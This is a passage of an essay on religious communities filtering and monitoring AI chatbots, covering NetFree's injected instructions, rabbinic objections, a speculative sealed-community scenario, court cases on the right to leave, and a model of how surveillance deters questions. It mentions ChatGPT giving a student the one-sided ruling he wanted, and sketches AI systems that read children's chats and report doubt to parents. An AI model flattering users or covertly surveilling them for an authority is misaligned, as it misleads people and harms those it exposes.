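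The newsletter's explanation was that an office worker with internet access uses AI for particular tasks, while someone with only a basic phone asks it about everything, so AI becomes a "window to the world". The main concern was children, who would "ask questions and receive answers we would not want them to ask or receive". Nothing in the newsletter suggests that the blocks report anyone.

People who need AI for work can often use it through a filter instead. NetFree's staff review websites before users can open them, but they cannot review a chatbot's replies in advance, because the chatbot writes each one on the spot. NetFree therefore inserts its own instructions into the AI service, telling the model what it may not discuss. On the advice of leading rabbis, it restricts anything that Jewish law considers inappropriate, as well as questions of faith and the Torah. NetFree says it restricts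 these religious subjects because the models learn from the whole internet, including unreliable sources. It compares asking them about the Torah to discussing it with a Christian who knows both religions. A believer who wants help with a doubt should therefore get the same refusal as someone who has stopped believing.

Instructions to a language model are less dependable than an ordinary web filter, which can check an address against a list and refuse to load the page. The model has to interpret the instruction and may misjudge whether a question falls under it. NetFree admits that it cannot guarantee the result. The company that filters the computers in Bnei Brak, which Spiriton does not name, says it also uses instructions. TAG's founder has conceded that control over AI is not yet effective, according to NEWSru.co.il.

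### Rabbi Chuta's objections

Better filters would not satisfy Rabbi Binyamin Chuta, a Sephardic authority on Jewish law who heads a study institute for married men and often appears in Haredi media. He told Spiriton that AI does far more damage to Haredim than to other people because everything in their society follows the Torah's perspective, and an outside perspective disrupts all of it. He thinks this also applies to politics and leadership, since a chatbot that gains control over people will pull them in its own directions. The exchange about the army gives his view some support, because an American company's AI product advised a young man to defy his rabbis on one of the most bitterly disputed questions in Israel.

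Chuta also worries about marriage. A man at his yeshiva told him that he and his wife had not spoken for four months. When Chuta asked how this was possible, since in most quarrels one side gives in after a day or two, the man said he had discovered that his wife was having heart-to-heart conversations with an AI and no longer needed him. This is the husband's version, passed on by a rabbi, and the wife might say that she turned to the AI because the marriage was already unhappy. Still, it is plausible that someone with another source of comfort has less reason to make up, and the rabbis in Lakewood had the same fear.

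Chuta's main objection concerns authority. Haredim submit to their rabbi's judgment, he said, and "even a rich and wise person does what the rabbi tells him". People who come to trust an AI will follow its answers instead, and some already consult it in place of a rabbi. He thinks AI produces a lot of nonsense today but will improve. Even if it never made a mistake, he said, "it will be a rabbi that gives permission for everything", because it presents every opinion on a question of Jewish law and the user then picks the easiest. Chuta would never tell someone about the opposing opinions and let him do whatever he wanted. Jewish tradition instructs people to find themselves a rabbi, and he believes an AI can never be one.

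In the army exchange, ChatGPT did not behave quite as Chuta describes, because it gave a firm ruling and left out the other side. But the ruling was the one the student wanted, which is close to what Chuta means by a rabbi who permits everything. He is also right that a human rabbi may know a couple or a family and notice what a one-sided account leaves out.

Malki would disagree with Chuta about whether people should hear the other opinions. She complained of growing up "in a world in which there is only one answer". A member who wants to stay can accept a single answer as part of the life he has chosen, but someone deciding whether to stay needs to hear the others, and Chuta's rule would keep her from hearing them. His position does not depend on surveillance, though, and he did not propose that anyone read people's conversations. He also does not seem to keep AI out of his own family,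 since he said that his daughters, two of whom work in graphic design and accounting, use it regularly.

### If the filter kept a record

The Satmar Rebbe, a Hasidic leader, has told his followers to report people who have a connection to AI. In an emergency address on 28 May 2026, broadcast live to Satmar institutions around the world, he said that families could keep earlier devices out of their homes, but AI was everywhere and parents had no way to supervise it. According to Israel National News, he said that anyone who knows of such a person must tell the institution's administration at once, and that whoever stays silent "bears the sin". The site's Hebrew edition called this an unusual step. The Haredi news site Kikar HaShabbat has also described a Satmar yeshiva in Queens asking the public to report any student who visits a computer room.

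An informer of this kind usually knows only that someone uses AI, not what they asked. He may have noticed the phone or seen a student go into a computer room. His report still goes to people who may control a child's place at school. The duty to inform also makes it dangerous to mention a chatbot, even to a friend.

Software could reveal the questions users ask AI, but it is unclear whether any Haredi filter company records these conversations. According to its help page, NetFree inspects the images a chatbot generates before the user sees them, but the page does not mention logging or reporting what people write.

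This would require little technical change. A filter that inserts instructions into a conversation presumably has access to it and could keep a copy. A second AI model could then summarise the copy or sort it into topics, much as Meta's system sorts teenagers' questions for their parents. Refusals could also trigger alerts. When NetFree's instructions work, the chatbot replies that NetFree does not allow it to discuss the subject, and a program could easily detect that sentence.

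A record would also change who benefits when a filter fails. In Bnei Brak the failure helped the student, who got an answer to a question he could not ask anyone else. If the filter had kept a copy, the same failure would have let him have a long, candid conversation about being attracted to men that someone else could read, whereas a working filter would have stopped him after the first message.

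A weekly summary sent to Malki's parents might have listed "leaving the community" and "anger with parents" while she was still working out how to tell them and they were trying to arrange her marriage. They might have listened to her, or they might have taken away the device and hurried the wedding. Unlike the conversations on Rabbi AI, a filter's reports would probably go to a parent, a school or a local rabbi, and the user might not be able to choose when.

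Filter companies have a commercial reason not to send such reports. Several of David's friends removed their stricter filters because the restrictions made AI less useful for work, and a filter that passed on conversations would give users another reason to remove it. A family could not remove the filter so easily if its school required it, as Bnos Menachem did for every device in a student's home.

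## Could AI monitoring close off the way out? An argument about the far future

People who need AI for work have a reason to loosen their filters, but that reason could disappear in a much richer future where nobody has to work. Some people who think about the long-term effects of AI worry that a strict religious community could then shut out other views so thoroughly that its beliefs would barely change over generations. They imagine Christian parents in the year 3000 still teaching their children at home that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

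### How a community could seal itself off

The argument sets aside several larger dangers by assuming that AI does not seize power, that no person or government uses it to dominate everyone else, and that taxes on AI companies pay for a basic income. It also assumes that governments treat closed communities roughly as they do now.

In this future the outside world becomes more frightening. New ideas currently spread only as fast as people can write and film them, and a small movement rarely has enough talent to hold its followers' attention. AI could produce media for any movement, test thousands of provocative positions and keep the ones that attract people. Fraudsters now study the very rich because the possible gain justifies the effort, but cheap AI could also make it worthwhile to compile a dossier on anybody and plan how to befriend or seduce them. Parents would have good reason to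 want to shield their children from this.

Shielding the child would also become much easier. Today, parents who reject mainstream culture have to check books and films, find alternative textbooks and live near like-minded families, and their children may later struggle to find work. AI could write novels that fit the family's beliefs and are as gripping as any bestseller, or teach university-level calculus without mentioning evolution. It could read every message a child sends, alert the parents to the first signs of doubt and suggest how to respond. With a basic income, the child would not need outside qualifications. If medicine also stopped people from dying of old age, the elders who made the rules might still be enforcing them centuries later.

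Nobody has to plan this on a large scale. A pastor might ask an AI how the technology will affect his congregation, and learn that its members will gradually lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it. He asks for advice and gets a plan that includes filters, monitoring and lessons that prepare teenagers to resist doubt, and some families follow it.

Whether closed communities will open up by themselves depends largely on whether people want their beliefs to follow the evidence. Optimists expect that people will want this, given enough time and information. Pessimists think most people would rather keep a belief that is central to who they are than accept whatever they would believe if they were wiser and better informed. They expect that a devout man whose AI told him his religion was false would find another AI.

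Even the pessimists are not confident that this will happen, and they offer the scenario as a possibility worth exploring. They do think advanced AI is unlikely to lead to a world where most people are open to reason. The closed communities might turn out to be a small minority, but the pessimists would still find that sad.

The claim about psychology is plausible for many believers, but the argument may rest on an overestimate of what filtering can do. Megan Phelps-Roper's doubts began with scripture, and those of Yisroel, the Hasidic man in Fader's study, began with the religious texts he read at school. Even a perfect filter would have left them those texts. Monitoring would have been a greater threat to them, because it could have revealed their doubts to a parent or teacher almost at once. But children who know that an AI reads everything they write will learn not to write down their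 doubts. In the year 3000, members of such a community might still recite the same beliefs without anyone knowing how many of them held those beliefs.

### Would anyone build such an AI?

One objection is that no major developer would build an AI that keeps people ignorant. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, and some critics of the argument read these as requiring objectivity. Others reply that the documents give considerable control to whoever sets up the assistant, and would probably let Christian parents use it to teach their children that the Earth is young. An AI tutor could also leave out evolution without saying anything false. NetFree, the Orthodox filter company, already instructs a chatbot not to discuss questions of faith.

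Customers who wanted a more obliging AI could also buy one from a competitor unless governments banned it. Defenders of the argument dislike that remedy because a company or a government would then decide how much everyone's beliefs must be challenged. Some critics still expect governments to stop people from forcing others to use only AIs that lie to them. The defenders point out that the United States already lets parents educate their children at home.

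Another objection is that closed AIs will exist but probably can't keep everyone away from open ones. Sooner or later a curious teenager would find an honest chatbot that acted in her interest. If she seemed to be in a bad situation, it could persuade her to keep talking until they had discussed everything. This is roughly what happened in Shomrim's test in Bnei Brak, where ChatGPT told a supposed yeshiva student behind a very strict filter how to contact support groups.

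Defenders answer that parents could reasonably have their own AI watch a child's conversations with any other chatbot. A dishonest chatbot might spend months gaining a girl's trust to take her money, and an honest one might take just as long to talk her out of her religion. Both would look to her parents like persuasive strangers who want to stay in contact, and an AI that can detect one can detect the other. The lawsuits against Character.AI suggest that such parents would have some reason to worry.

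This is a good argument for having an AI monitor the conversation, but a weaker one for telling the parents what their daughter said. The AI could warn her that a chatbot was flattering her, or block a request for money, and alert her parents only if she seemed to be in danger. Many parents would probably accept that, but not those who think losing her faith is the worst thing that could happen to her. Better detection of manipulation would not settle their disagreement with her.

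### What a right to leave requires

In this scenario, a woman who wanted to leave in the year 3000 would be physically free to do so. Political theorists disagree about whether that is enough.

Chandran Kukathas thinks the freedom to leave is very nearly enough to make a community's authority over its members legitimate. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he treats religious and cultural communities as associations that their members are free to leave. A community may live by rules that outsiders consider unjust, but it may not enslave people or hold them by force, and there must be a wider society willing to take in those who leave. He does not think leaving has to be easy. The prospect of losing a great deal may determine what a person decides, but in his view she is still free to decide otherwise. He also does not require communities to educate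 children for life elsewhere.

On this view, the state should not stop a church from reading its members' searches as long as they can leave. The state could step in if the church used the reports to catch someone who was leaving and physically stop her. Kukathas has a serious reason for setting such a low standard, because a state with the power to make every community liberal could use that power badly. But a community can put a lot of pressure on a doubter without using force. If her parents learn early that she plans to leave, they can stop paying for her studies or persuade her friends to avoid her. Kukathas would say that this makes leaving harder but doesn't prevent it.

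Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, replied to him and others in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that the people a community treats worst are often the least able to leave it. In many traditional groups, girls receive less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up with little sense that they could live any other way. Malki, who left a Hasidic community in Israel, had been taught that there were no normal people outside, and her parents wanted to marry her off quickly. Okin thought a right to leave had to be one that such a person could realistically use. Reporting a girl's doubts to parents who can arrange her marriage would fail this test, because she would lose the time she needed to find work and somewhere to live.

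Leslie Green, a philosopher of law, wrote about minorities inside minorities, such as gay members of a strict religious group. In *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994) he argued that leaving a religion is so painful and risky that staying does not prove consent. Members therefore need some rights against the group while they still belong to it. Many of Fader's double lifers did not want to leave at all. If Green is right, they have a claim to keep their messages private even if they stay for the rest of their lives. Okin agreed that women should not have to give up their community to be treated fairly.

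People deciding whether to leave also need to know how others have left. The reviewer at Thing of Things considers this the most important information for them because it shows that leaving is possible and what it involves. The reviewer also thinks a demanding community should never let a member disappear without explanation. In the sealed community, a filter could remove every account by a former member, and the monitoring system could report anyone who searched for one.

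Kukathas's defenders can object that Okin and Green ask for something with no clear limit. Almost any upbringing makes some lives hard to imagine, and a government that tried to make leaving easy for everyone would have to interfere in many homes. A government also cannot order a mother to phone her son. Courts in Oklahoma and Norway have had to decide how far the law can go.

### A resignation letter in Oklahoma

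Marian Guinn, the Oklahoma woman whose elders told their congregation about her relationship, was a divorced mother when she joined the Church of Christ in Collinsville. The elders told her to repent, or they would tell the congregation and instruct its members to avoid her. In September 1981 she wrote to resign before they could. They replied that their church had no provision for resignation because its members were a family, and they went ahead. They also informed other Churches of Christ nearby. A jury awarded her $390,000.

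In *Guinn v. Church of Christ of Collinsville* (1989), Oklahoma's Supreme Court protected the church elders' discipline of Guinn only up to her resignation. The court reasoned that she had consented to discipline by joining the church but had not given up her right to leave. It ordered a new trial because the damages could cover only what the elders did after she resigned.

Kukathas could accept nearly all of this. The church may be as strict as it likes with its members, but it has to recognise that people can stop being members. But Guinn could use this rule only because the elders told her their plans in advance, which gave her time to resign by letter. Software that sends a woman's searches straight to her pastor gives her no such warning, and he may discuss them with the other elders before she knows he has seen them. On the court's reasoning, that discussion would probably count as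 disciplining a member. She would have a much better case if the church kept reading her reports after she resigned.

### Norway and the Jehovah's Witnesses

A dispute in Norway raised the question of whether the state may stop supporting a religious community that makes leaving too painful. The government pays registered communities a grant for each member, roughly in line with what it spends on the Church of Norway. In 2021 the Jehovah's Witnesses applied for grants for 12,727 people. A former member then wrote to the government about how the Witnesses treat people who leave. In 2022 officials refused the grant and cancelled the registration. The Witnesses also lost the right to conduct legally recognised marriages, though they could still meet and preach.

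A court in Oslo upheld these decisions in 2024, and an appeal court overturned them in 2025. Norway's Supreme Court ruled for the Witnesses on 29 April 2026. According to the court's English summary, *Decisions to deny Jehovah’s Witnesses state funding and registration were invalid* (2026), all five justices agreed that the state had not proved that the Witnesses violated children's rights. They split three to two on whether shunning violates members' right to leave.

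Witnesses must stop associating with anyone who resigns, just as they do with anyone the elders expel. People who live in the same household may continue ordinary family life but no longer share their religious life. Relatives who live elsewhere may be in touch only about necessary family matters.

Justice Therese Steen wrote for the majority in the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2026-1009-A* (2026). She began with earlier cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had held that military officers in Greece put improper pressure on their subordinates when they tried to convert them, but that a door-to-door Jehovah's Witness did not. Steen reasoned that people are also entitled to protection from undue pressure to stay in a religion.

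She accepted that shunning can put clear psychological pressure on members, but did not consider the pressure undue. Nobody threatens people who are thinking of leaving, and the pressure follows from a doctrine they knew about when they joined. The remaining members also have a right to choose their own company. Witnesses go to ordinary schools, work with other Norwegians and are scattered across the country, so someone who leaves does not lose all contact with society.

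Steen also noted that nobody had produced a systematic study showing that shunning keeps people from resigning. Most of the witnesses who described its harm had left despite knowing about it. This standard is hard to meet because people who stay for fear of losing their families are unlikely to say so in court, since they could lose their families by testifying. The appeal court had accepted that some members stay for this reason.

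Justice Thomas Poulsen, who wrote the dissent, thought the state needed to show only a real risk that shunning violated the right to leave. He argued that people give up many freedoms when they join a strict religion, so it matters all the more that they can recover them by leaving. For him the question was how far a religious community may influence its members to cut off contact, not whether the state can order them to keep it up. If a brother stops calling purely out of his own conviction, the community is hardly putting undue pressure on anyone. But the Witnesses instruct members to break off contact, can expel one who persists in seeing a former member who isn't in his family, and intend the loss to be painful enough to bring people back. Poulsen had considerable doubts about whether the pressure on adults was undue. He was firmer about teenagers, whose relationship with their parents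 would change radically, especially once they moved out.

Jehovah's Witnesses (2026) welcomed the ruling as final but overstated it by saying the court had found their practices "fully in compliance with Norwegian and international law". The majority decided that the state had not proved enough to withhold money and registration. Steen did not rule out that expulsion could violate a particular child's rights, and said her view might change if there were evidence that the Witnesses expelled minors on any scale. The court knew of one such case, involving a 17-year-old.

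Both justices cited the European Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion* (2026), delivered that March, for the principle that religious freedom includes a right to leave. The opinion arose from a dispute in Ukraine over whether a nun who left her convent in 2017 had a right to live there. Steen knew of no case in which the European Court had settled what the right to leave requires of a religious community.

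Several of her reasons would not apply in the sealed community of the year 3000. Its children would not meet outsiders at school or work, and a teenager who had read only AI-written books approved by her parents could hardly know what she was giving up when she joined. Some of those reasons are already weaker in Kiryas Joel, where one religious group dominates the village and controls the schools.

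The Norwegian case suggests how a court might treat such software, although it did not involve any. Steen said that Witnesses may be completely passive. A woman who has stopped believing can therefore stay away from meetings, say nothing and keep her family. If elders received reports of her searches, they could discover that she rejected their teaching, which is a ground for expulsion. If they then used the searches to threaten her with the consequences of leaving, the pressure would be direct, and she would have better evidence than the state had. Poulsen might object to a rule that required the software, even without proof that it had kept anyone from leaving.

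She might also invoke the right not to reveal her beliefs, which the European Court recognised in *Dimitras and Others v. Greece* (2010). That case was against a government. The European Convention on Human Rights can also require governments to protect people from one another, but it is uncertain whether that duty would cover a church that reads a member's searches with her consent.

A teenager's position is weaker still. The Norwegian government defines "negative social control" as systematic supervision, pressure, threats or coercion that makes a person live by the norms of a family or group. Software that checks a girl's messages for signs of unbelief would seem to fit. But Steen held that the state can refuse a grant over such control only if it is about as serious as forced marriage. A law commission also advised against banning it in the law on parents and children, because it saw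 no clear line between acceptable and excessive parental control. From the age of 15, a Norwegian can resign from a religion without her parents' permission, but she has no equally clear right to stop them from reading what she asks an AI while she decides.

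## What the cases share and where they differ

Suppose someone begins to have doubts and types "Do I still have to believe this?" into a search engine or a chatbot. The table shows what would happen to that question under each of the main systems covered so far, assuming the system works as its makers describe and the person types nothing else that would set off an alert.

| System | What it records | What it passes on | Who receives it | Does the person know? |
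|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant Eyes, WebChaver | A screenshot, if it takes one at that moment | Perhaps a blurred screenshot from the random sample | An ally or chaver | Knows about the software, but not when it takes screenshots |
| Accountable2You | The words of the search and the page title | The whole log or only alerts, depending on the settings | An accountability partner | Knows about the software |
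| Ever Accountable | An AI model reads the screen | Probably nothing, because it looks for sexual content | An accountability partner | Knows about the software |
| Gaggle | What a student writes or searches for on a school account | Nothing | Nobody, unless the student also seems to be in danger | Usually knows that the school monitors |
| Securly's Parent AI View | Chats with AI on school devices | "Insights" of unspecified detail | Parents | Unclear |
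| Character.AI | The chat, though under-18s can no longer have open-ended ones | Time spent and the names of characters | A parent whom the teenager invited | Yes |
| ChatGPT with linked accounts | The conversation | Nothing | Nobody, unless the teenager also seems to be in danger | Knows about the link |
| Meta AI with supervision | The conversation | Probably the topic "Spirituality" | The supervising parent | Yes, and can see the same list |
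| A monitoring keyboard | Everything the child types | Depends on the app | Parents | May not know, or may have forgotten |
| A family account under the CHATBOT Act (April text) | The conversation | The full record, with tools to analyse it | A parent | The company need not say when a parent reads it |
| Faith Assistant | The conversation | The conversation without a name, and topic counts | Whichever staff the church chooses | Depends on what the church discloses |
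| Rabbi AI | The conversation | Nothing, unless the user asks for a rabbi | A rabbi | Yes, by Aish's account |
| NetFree's filtered chatbot | Unknown | Nothing that anyone has reported | Nobody, as far as is known | Sees the refusal |

The table leaves out kosher phones without internet access because they give the person nowhere to type the question. It also leaves out the cameras at Lakepointe Church because they could not capture a typed question.

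None of these companies advertises its product as a way to find doubters. The systems collect questions that reveal doubt while scanning for something else, such as pornography or signs of suicide, or because they have to answer them. The more a system sends beyond what it was scanning for, the more exposed those questions are. ChatGPT's alerts contain only what the system was scanning for, while a full log from Accountable2You also contains everything around it.

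Who receives the reports matters at least as much as the software. People usually know the software is there, but they can rarely tell whether the recipient will read a particular line of a report, so they have to guess how risky it is to ask a question.

### The price of a question

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how such a guess might work. Let *q* be the chance that a question reaches someone with authority over the person, and *S* the sanction, meaning everything she would lose if it did. She asks the question if the answer is worth more to her than *q* × *S*.

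Suppose she values an answer at 5 and keeping her family at 1,000. If one question in a thousand reaches her father, the expected loss from asking is 1, so she asks. If one in a hundred reaches him, the expected loss is 10, so she keeps the question to herself, even though her father has not punished her or learned that she has a question.

Several things have to happen before a question reaches an authority, and *q* is the product of their probabilities. If the software captures half of the screens on which she types a question, sends a tenth of those to her father, and he can read and understand one in fifty of the screenshots he gets, *q* is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.001. If the company blurred the text less, so that he could understand one in five, *q* would rise to 0.01 without the software taking more screenshots.

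Her decision depends on what she believes *q* to be, which may be very different from the true figure. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes a similar point from Germany's Constitutional Court, which said that someone who is unsure whether deviant behaviour is recorded or passed on "will try not to attract attention by such behaviour". A father who never opens the reports can therefore deter his daughter as much as one who reads them all, if she doesn't know whether he reads them.

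One question is rarely enough for someone to leave a religion. Yisroel, the Hasidic man in Fader's study, read and argued for nine years before he first broke a commandment. If each question has the same chance *q* of reaching an authority, the chance that none of *n* questions does is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For 200 questions, this is about 82% when *q* is 0.001 and about 13% when *q* is 0.01. A small risk per question can therefore make it very likely that an authority learns of a person's doubts before she is ready to leave.

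The formula assumes that the chance of one question being noticed doesn't depend on whether the others are. This is unrealistic, partly because some recipients are much more attentive than others. Suppose half of all fathers never look at the reports and the other half notice one question in fifty. The average *q* is still 0.01, but about 51% of daughters who asked 200 questions would have none of them noticed, instead of 13%. Nearly all of these daughters would have fathers who never look.

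Questions can also form a pattern. One search about whether Hell is real could be homework, but forty in a month are harder to explain. If *q* is 0.001 for her first hundred questions and 0.01 for the next hundred, her chance of asking all 200 without being discovered falls to about 33%. The formula gives only the chance of a first discovery, not how much that discovery reveals. If her father has a searchable record, the first question he notices may lead him to all the earlier ones.

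The penalty also changes over time, and usually shrinks as she prepares to leave. She may therefore face a harsher penalty if she is discovered after 20 questions than after 200, even though she has done less that her church would object to.

### Believers who get flagged

A church could try to detect doubt directly by having an AI model read its members' searches or chats. Suppose that 20 of its 1,000 members have serious doubts, and that the model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 18 doubters and 49 of the other 980 members, so only about 27% of the 67 people flagged would be doubters.

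A flagged member is still about 13 times as likely to be a doubter as a member chosen at random. A pastor might do little harm by using the list to decide whom to invite for coffee, but one who assumed everyone on it was a doubter would be wrong about nearly three people in four.

If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of believers, the list would include about 10 of them, and most people on it would be doubters. That accuracy might be hard to reach, because believers look up the same things as doubters when they prepare lessons, write school essays or argue with atheists, as Yisroel did when he first joined the online forums. The errors also add up if the model makes a new list every week. If it wrongly flagged 5% of believers each week and the errors were independent, about 93% of believers would appear on at least one list within a year. In practice the same people, such as a teacher who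 runs a class on objections to the faith, would probably keep appearing.

A smaller share of alerts is false when what the software looks for is more common. E-2 Unlimited Technologies (2026) sells Boundrees, an app that alerts parents to dangers such as grooming and self-harm. The company says that 8% of young people's online conversations contain something potentially harmful and that the app is over 95% accurate, but it doesn't define accuracy. If the app catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others, then out of 1,000 conversations it flags 76 harmful ones and 46 harmless ones. More than a third of its alerts would be false, even though harmful conversations are four times as common as doubters are in the church.

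False positives also affect the model's *q*. A firm believer has some reason not to read about atheism, even to answer a friend's questions, if she knows that doing so could put her on the list.

### Why refusing looks like guilt

Defenders of accountability software often say that nobody has to install it. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, explains why this freedom may not last. He starts from a standard economics example in which a buyer knows that a crate holds at most 100 oranges but cannot open it before paying. The seller may stay silent about the number but may not lie about it.

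A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because otherwise the buyer will assume there are fewer and pay less. Buyers then assume that a seller who says nothing has at most 99, so a seller with 99 speaks up too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, until buyers assume that any silent seller has the smallest number. Economists call this unraveling. Peppet, a law professor, applied it to personal information, including data from the monitors that some drivers let insurers put in their cars in return for a discount. Good drivers accept the monitors first, and after a while an insurer may assume that anyone who refuses drives badly.

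In the church of 1,000, 20 members (2%) are doubters. Suppose 900 of the believers agree to share reports with a leader, while the other 80 believers and all 20 doubters refuse. One refuser in five is then a doubter. If another 60 believers give in, the proportion rises to one in two. Without any threat or change in the rules, the last 20 believers now have a strong reason to share as well, even if they only wanted to keep their medical searches private.

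The leader may not need to read the reports. Peppet describes an insurer that gave families a discount if the parents monitored their teenager's driving. The insurer never received the data and took the parents' willingness to monitor as a sign that the family was careful. A church could likewise treat installing the software as proof of sincerity. Peppet also asks how suspicious a person would look after refusing a spouse's suggestion that they track each other's phones.

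The argument challenges a common remedy for privacy problems, giving people control over their own data, because someone with that control can be pressured to hand the data over. Google's rules for monitoring apps and the European exception for explicit consent both depend on a person's agreement, which means less when refusing counts against her.

Unraveling often stops before everyone has disclosed. Peppet cites a study of American salad dressings from before the law required nutrition labels. The makers of low-fat dressings printed the fat content, but many others left it out, partly because shoppers could not tell whether an unlabelled dressing was moderately or extremely fatty. Believers who refuse for ordinary reasons can protect doubters in a similar way. If 400 believers in the church refuse along with the 20 doubters, fewer than one refuser in 20 is a doubter.

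Religious doubt is also harder to verify than a count of oranges, which the buyer can check on delivery. A report covers only one device, so a doubter can share it and ask her questions on another, as some Haredi Jews do with a second phone. If unraveling were complete, everyone in a church would share reports and the leaders still would not know who believed. Doubters would lose the option of refusing openly, and those who couldn't afford a second device would also lose their privacy.

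### Do people stop asking?

The model predicts that people will ask less when they think an authority may be watching. This is hard to test because nobody can count the searches that people decide not to make. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early account of such "chilling effects", admitted in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

In June 2013, newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed PRISM, an American online surveillance programme, and their publication created a natural experiment. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects the Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He fitted one trend line to monthly views before June 2013 and another to those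 afterwards, and measured the gap between them.

Views fell by more than 30% immediately after the revelations. The fall was just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers because of two wars in Gaza. Views of the remaining articles had been growing by about 41,000 a month before the revelations, but afterwards they shrank by about 26,000 a month.

Some of the fall was unrelated to terrorism, because traffic to all of English Wikipedia fell by 15% in the same month. Subtracting this leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points. Penney could not use a true control group, since the news could have reached any reader, but he compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and power cuts. The sensitive articles lost 26% of their views and the infrastructure articles lost about 2%.

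*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in The Signpost, praised Penney's care but pointed out that he counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain part of the long decline. It explains the sudden drop less convincingly, unless people who read about terrorism switched to phones much faster that month than people who read about bridges.

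Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect on Google searches. They followed 282 search terms in eleven countries and had people rate each term's sensitivity, according to the abstract on The Living Library. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker reports that American searches for terms likely to get someone into trouble with the government fell by about 5%. In other countries, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder".

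The American result fits the model, because people mainly avoided the subjects that this watcher might punish. By the same logic, a church member whose pastor reads her searches might look up bombs without hesitation but avoid biblical criticism. The foreign result fits less well, since the American government had little power over people abroad and little reason to care about their eating disorders. Perhaps the news made them more cautious about privacy in general.

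The main evidence on the other side comes from *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, which tracked how Americans used the web for 30 weeks after the revelations. Interest in privacy rose briefly, then fell to or below its earlier level despite continued press coverage. Use of Tor, a system that hides what people browse, grew by at most 10% in the first six weeks. Far more people searched for the newborn Prince George on Microsoft's search engine than for anything connected with PRISM.

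This does not directly contradict Penney, because the study measured whether people read about privacy or adopted tools to protect it, while Penney measured whether they avoided certain subjects. A person can skip an article without installing anything. But if most people lost interest within weeks, it is harder to believe that fear of surveillance kept readers away from the same articles for more than a year.

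Survey evidence is also mixed. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, to avoid each of his topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62, slightly below the middle. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a telephone survey of Muslim Americans, who had more reason than most to expect attention from the authorities. About 77% said they did not know any other Muslims who had changed what they did online to avoid scrutiny, but people may not admit such things to a stranger on the phone, according to the article.

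All these studies concern a government that watches millions of people and punishes very few for what they read. A parent or pastor watches a handful of people and knows them all, so both *q* and *S* could be much larger. The closest evidence is CDT's 2022 survey, which measured students' discomfort with school monitoring but not their behaviour.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests what people tell a chatbot when they believe a parent or religious leader can read it. In the nearest experiment, reported in the preliminary draft *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed full-time American workers and told some of them that data from workplace surveillance can train AI to do their jobs. Those workers held back more of what they knew. Their motive was to protect their careers, but the result suggests that people will withhold information from a system once they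 understand how someone could use that information against them.

In Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, a researcher recalls a study in which some participants posted less and showed less emotion once they knew their social media use was being monitored. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* describes a laboratory study in which 157 people brainstormed on a video call. Those monitored by an AI resisted more than those monitored by a person. A church that used software instead of a person to read members' screens, hoping to seem less intrusive, might therefore meet more resistance.

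Many people now confide in chatbots despite some unease. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of 300 ChatGPT users, over 80% considered their chats sensitive, yet many had discussed their health or finances. DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products and benefits from such findings, reported in its *Survey* (2026) that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, doctor or other confidant. The model's explanation would be that people value the answers and think it unlikely that anyone they know will see the questions.

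Fear of a specific authority seems to make people more careful. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) describes interviews with women about asking chatbots for sexual and reproductive health advice. Nine of the women worried that the government could see these conversations, and one thought that certain prompts might be "red flags". Others did not consider the subject especially risky. How much a woman worries may depend on where she lives, as a doubter's worry would depend on which church they belong to.

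A better experiment would invite people to ask a chatbot about their faith and tell a randomly chosen half that someone they know will receive a summary. The researchers would have to be careful, because taking part could reveal who had doubts. Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence supports the direction of the effect the model predicts better than any estimate of its size.

Even a small effect on each question could matter to someone who needs to ask 200. The effect could also mislead the people who receive the reports. Penney now argues that digital systems encourage conformity as well as silence, according to Osgoode Hall Law School's *How Digital Surveillance Shapes Behaviour*. A member who conforms produces a clean report, which a parent or pastor may take as evidence of faith.

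### Comparing safeguards

The table applies the model to four possible protections and shows how each affects *q*, *S* and a person's ability to refuse.

| Safeguard | Chance that an authority learns of the question (*q*) | What the person could lose (*S*) | Ability to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on the device | Unchanged | Smaller, if the recipient has no history to search | Unchanged |
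| Narrow alerts | Much lower | Unchanged, if an alert does reveal the doubt | Less need to refuse, but refusing looks worse |
| Reports the user sees first | Unchanged, unless she can remove items | Somewhat smaller, because she can prepare | Unchanged |
| A partner without power over the user | Much lower, unless the partner tells someone | Small, if it goes no further than the partner | Greater, if she can change partners |

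With on-device detection, a model on the phone examines its contents without sending everything to a company. This protects the user from hackers and curious employees, but the parent or pastor may still get the same alert. For instance, when Boundrees detects something serious, it sends the parent the message that triggered the alert and some of the surrounding conversation. A doubter still benefits because the company keeps no record of her earlier questions for anyone to search.

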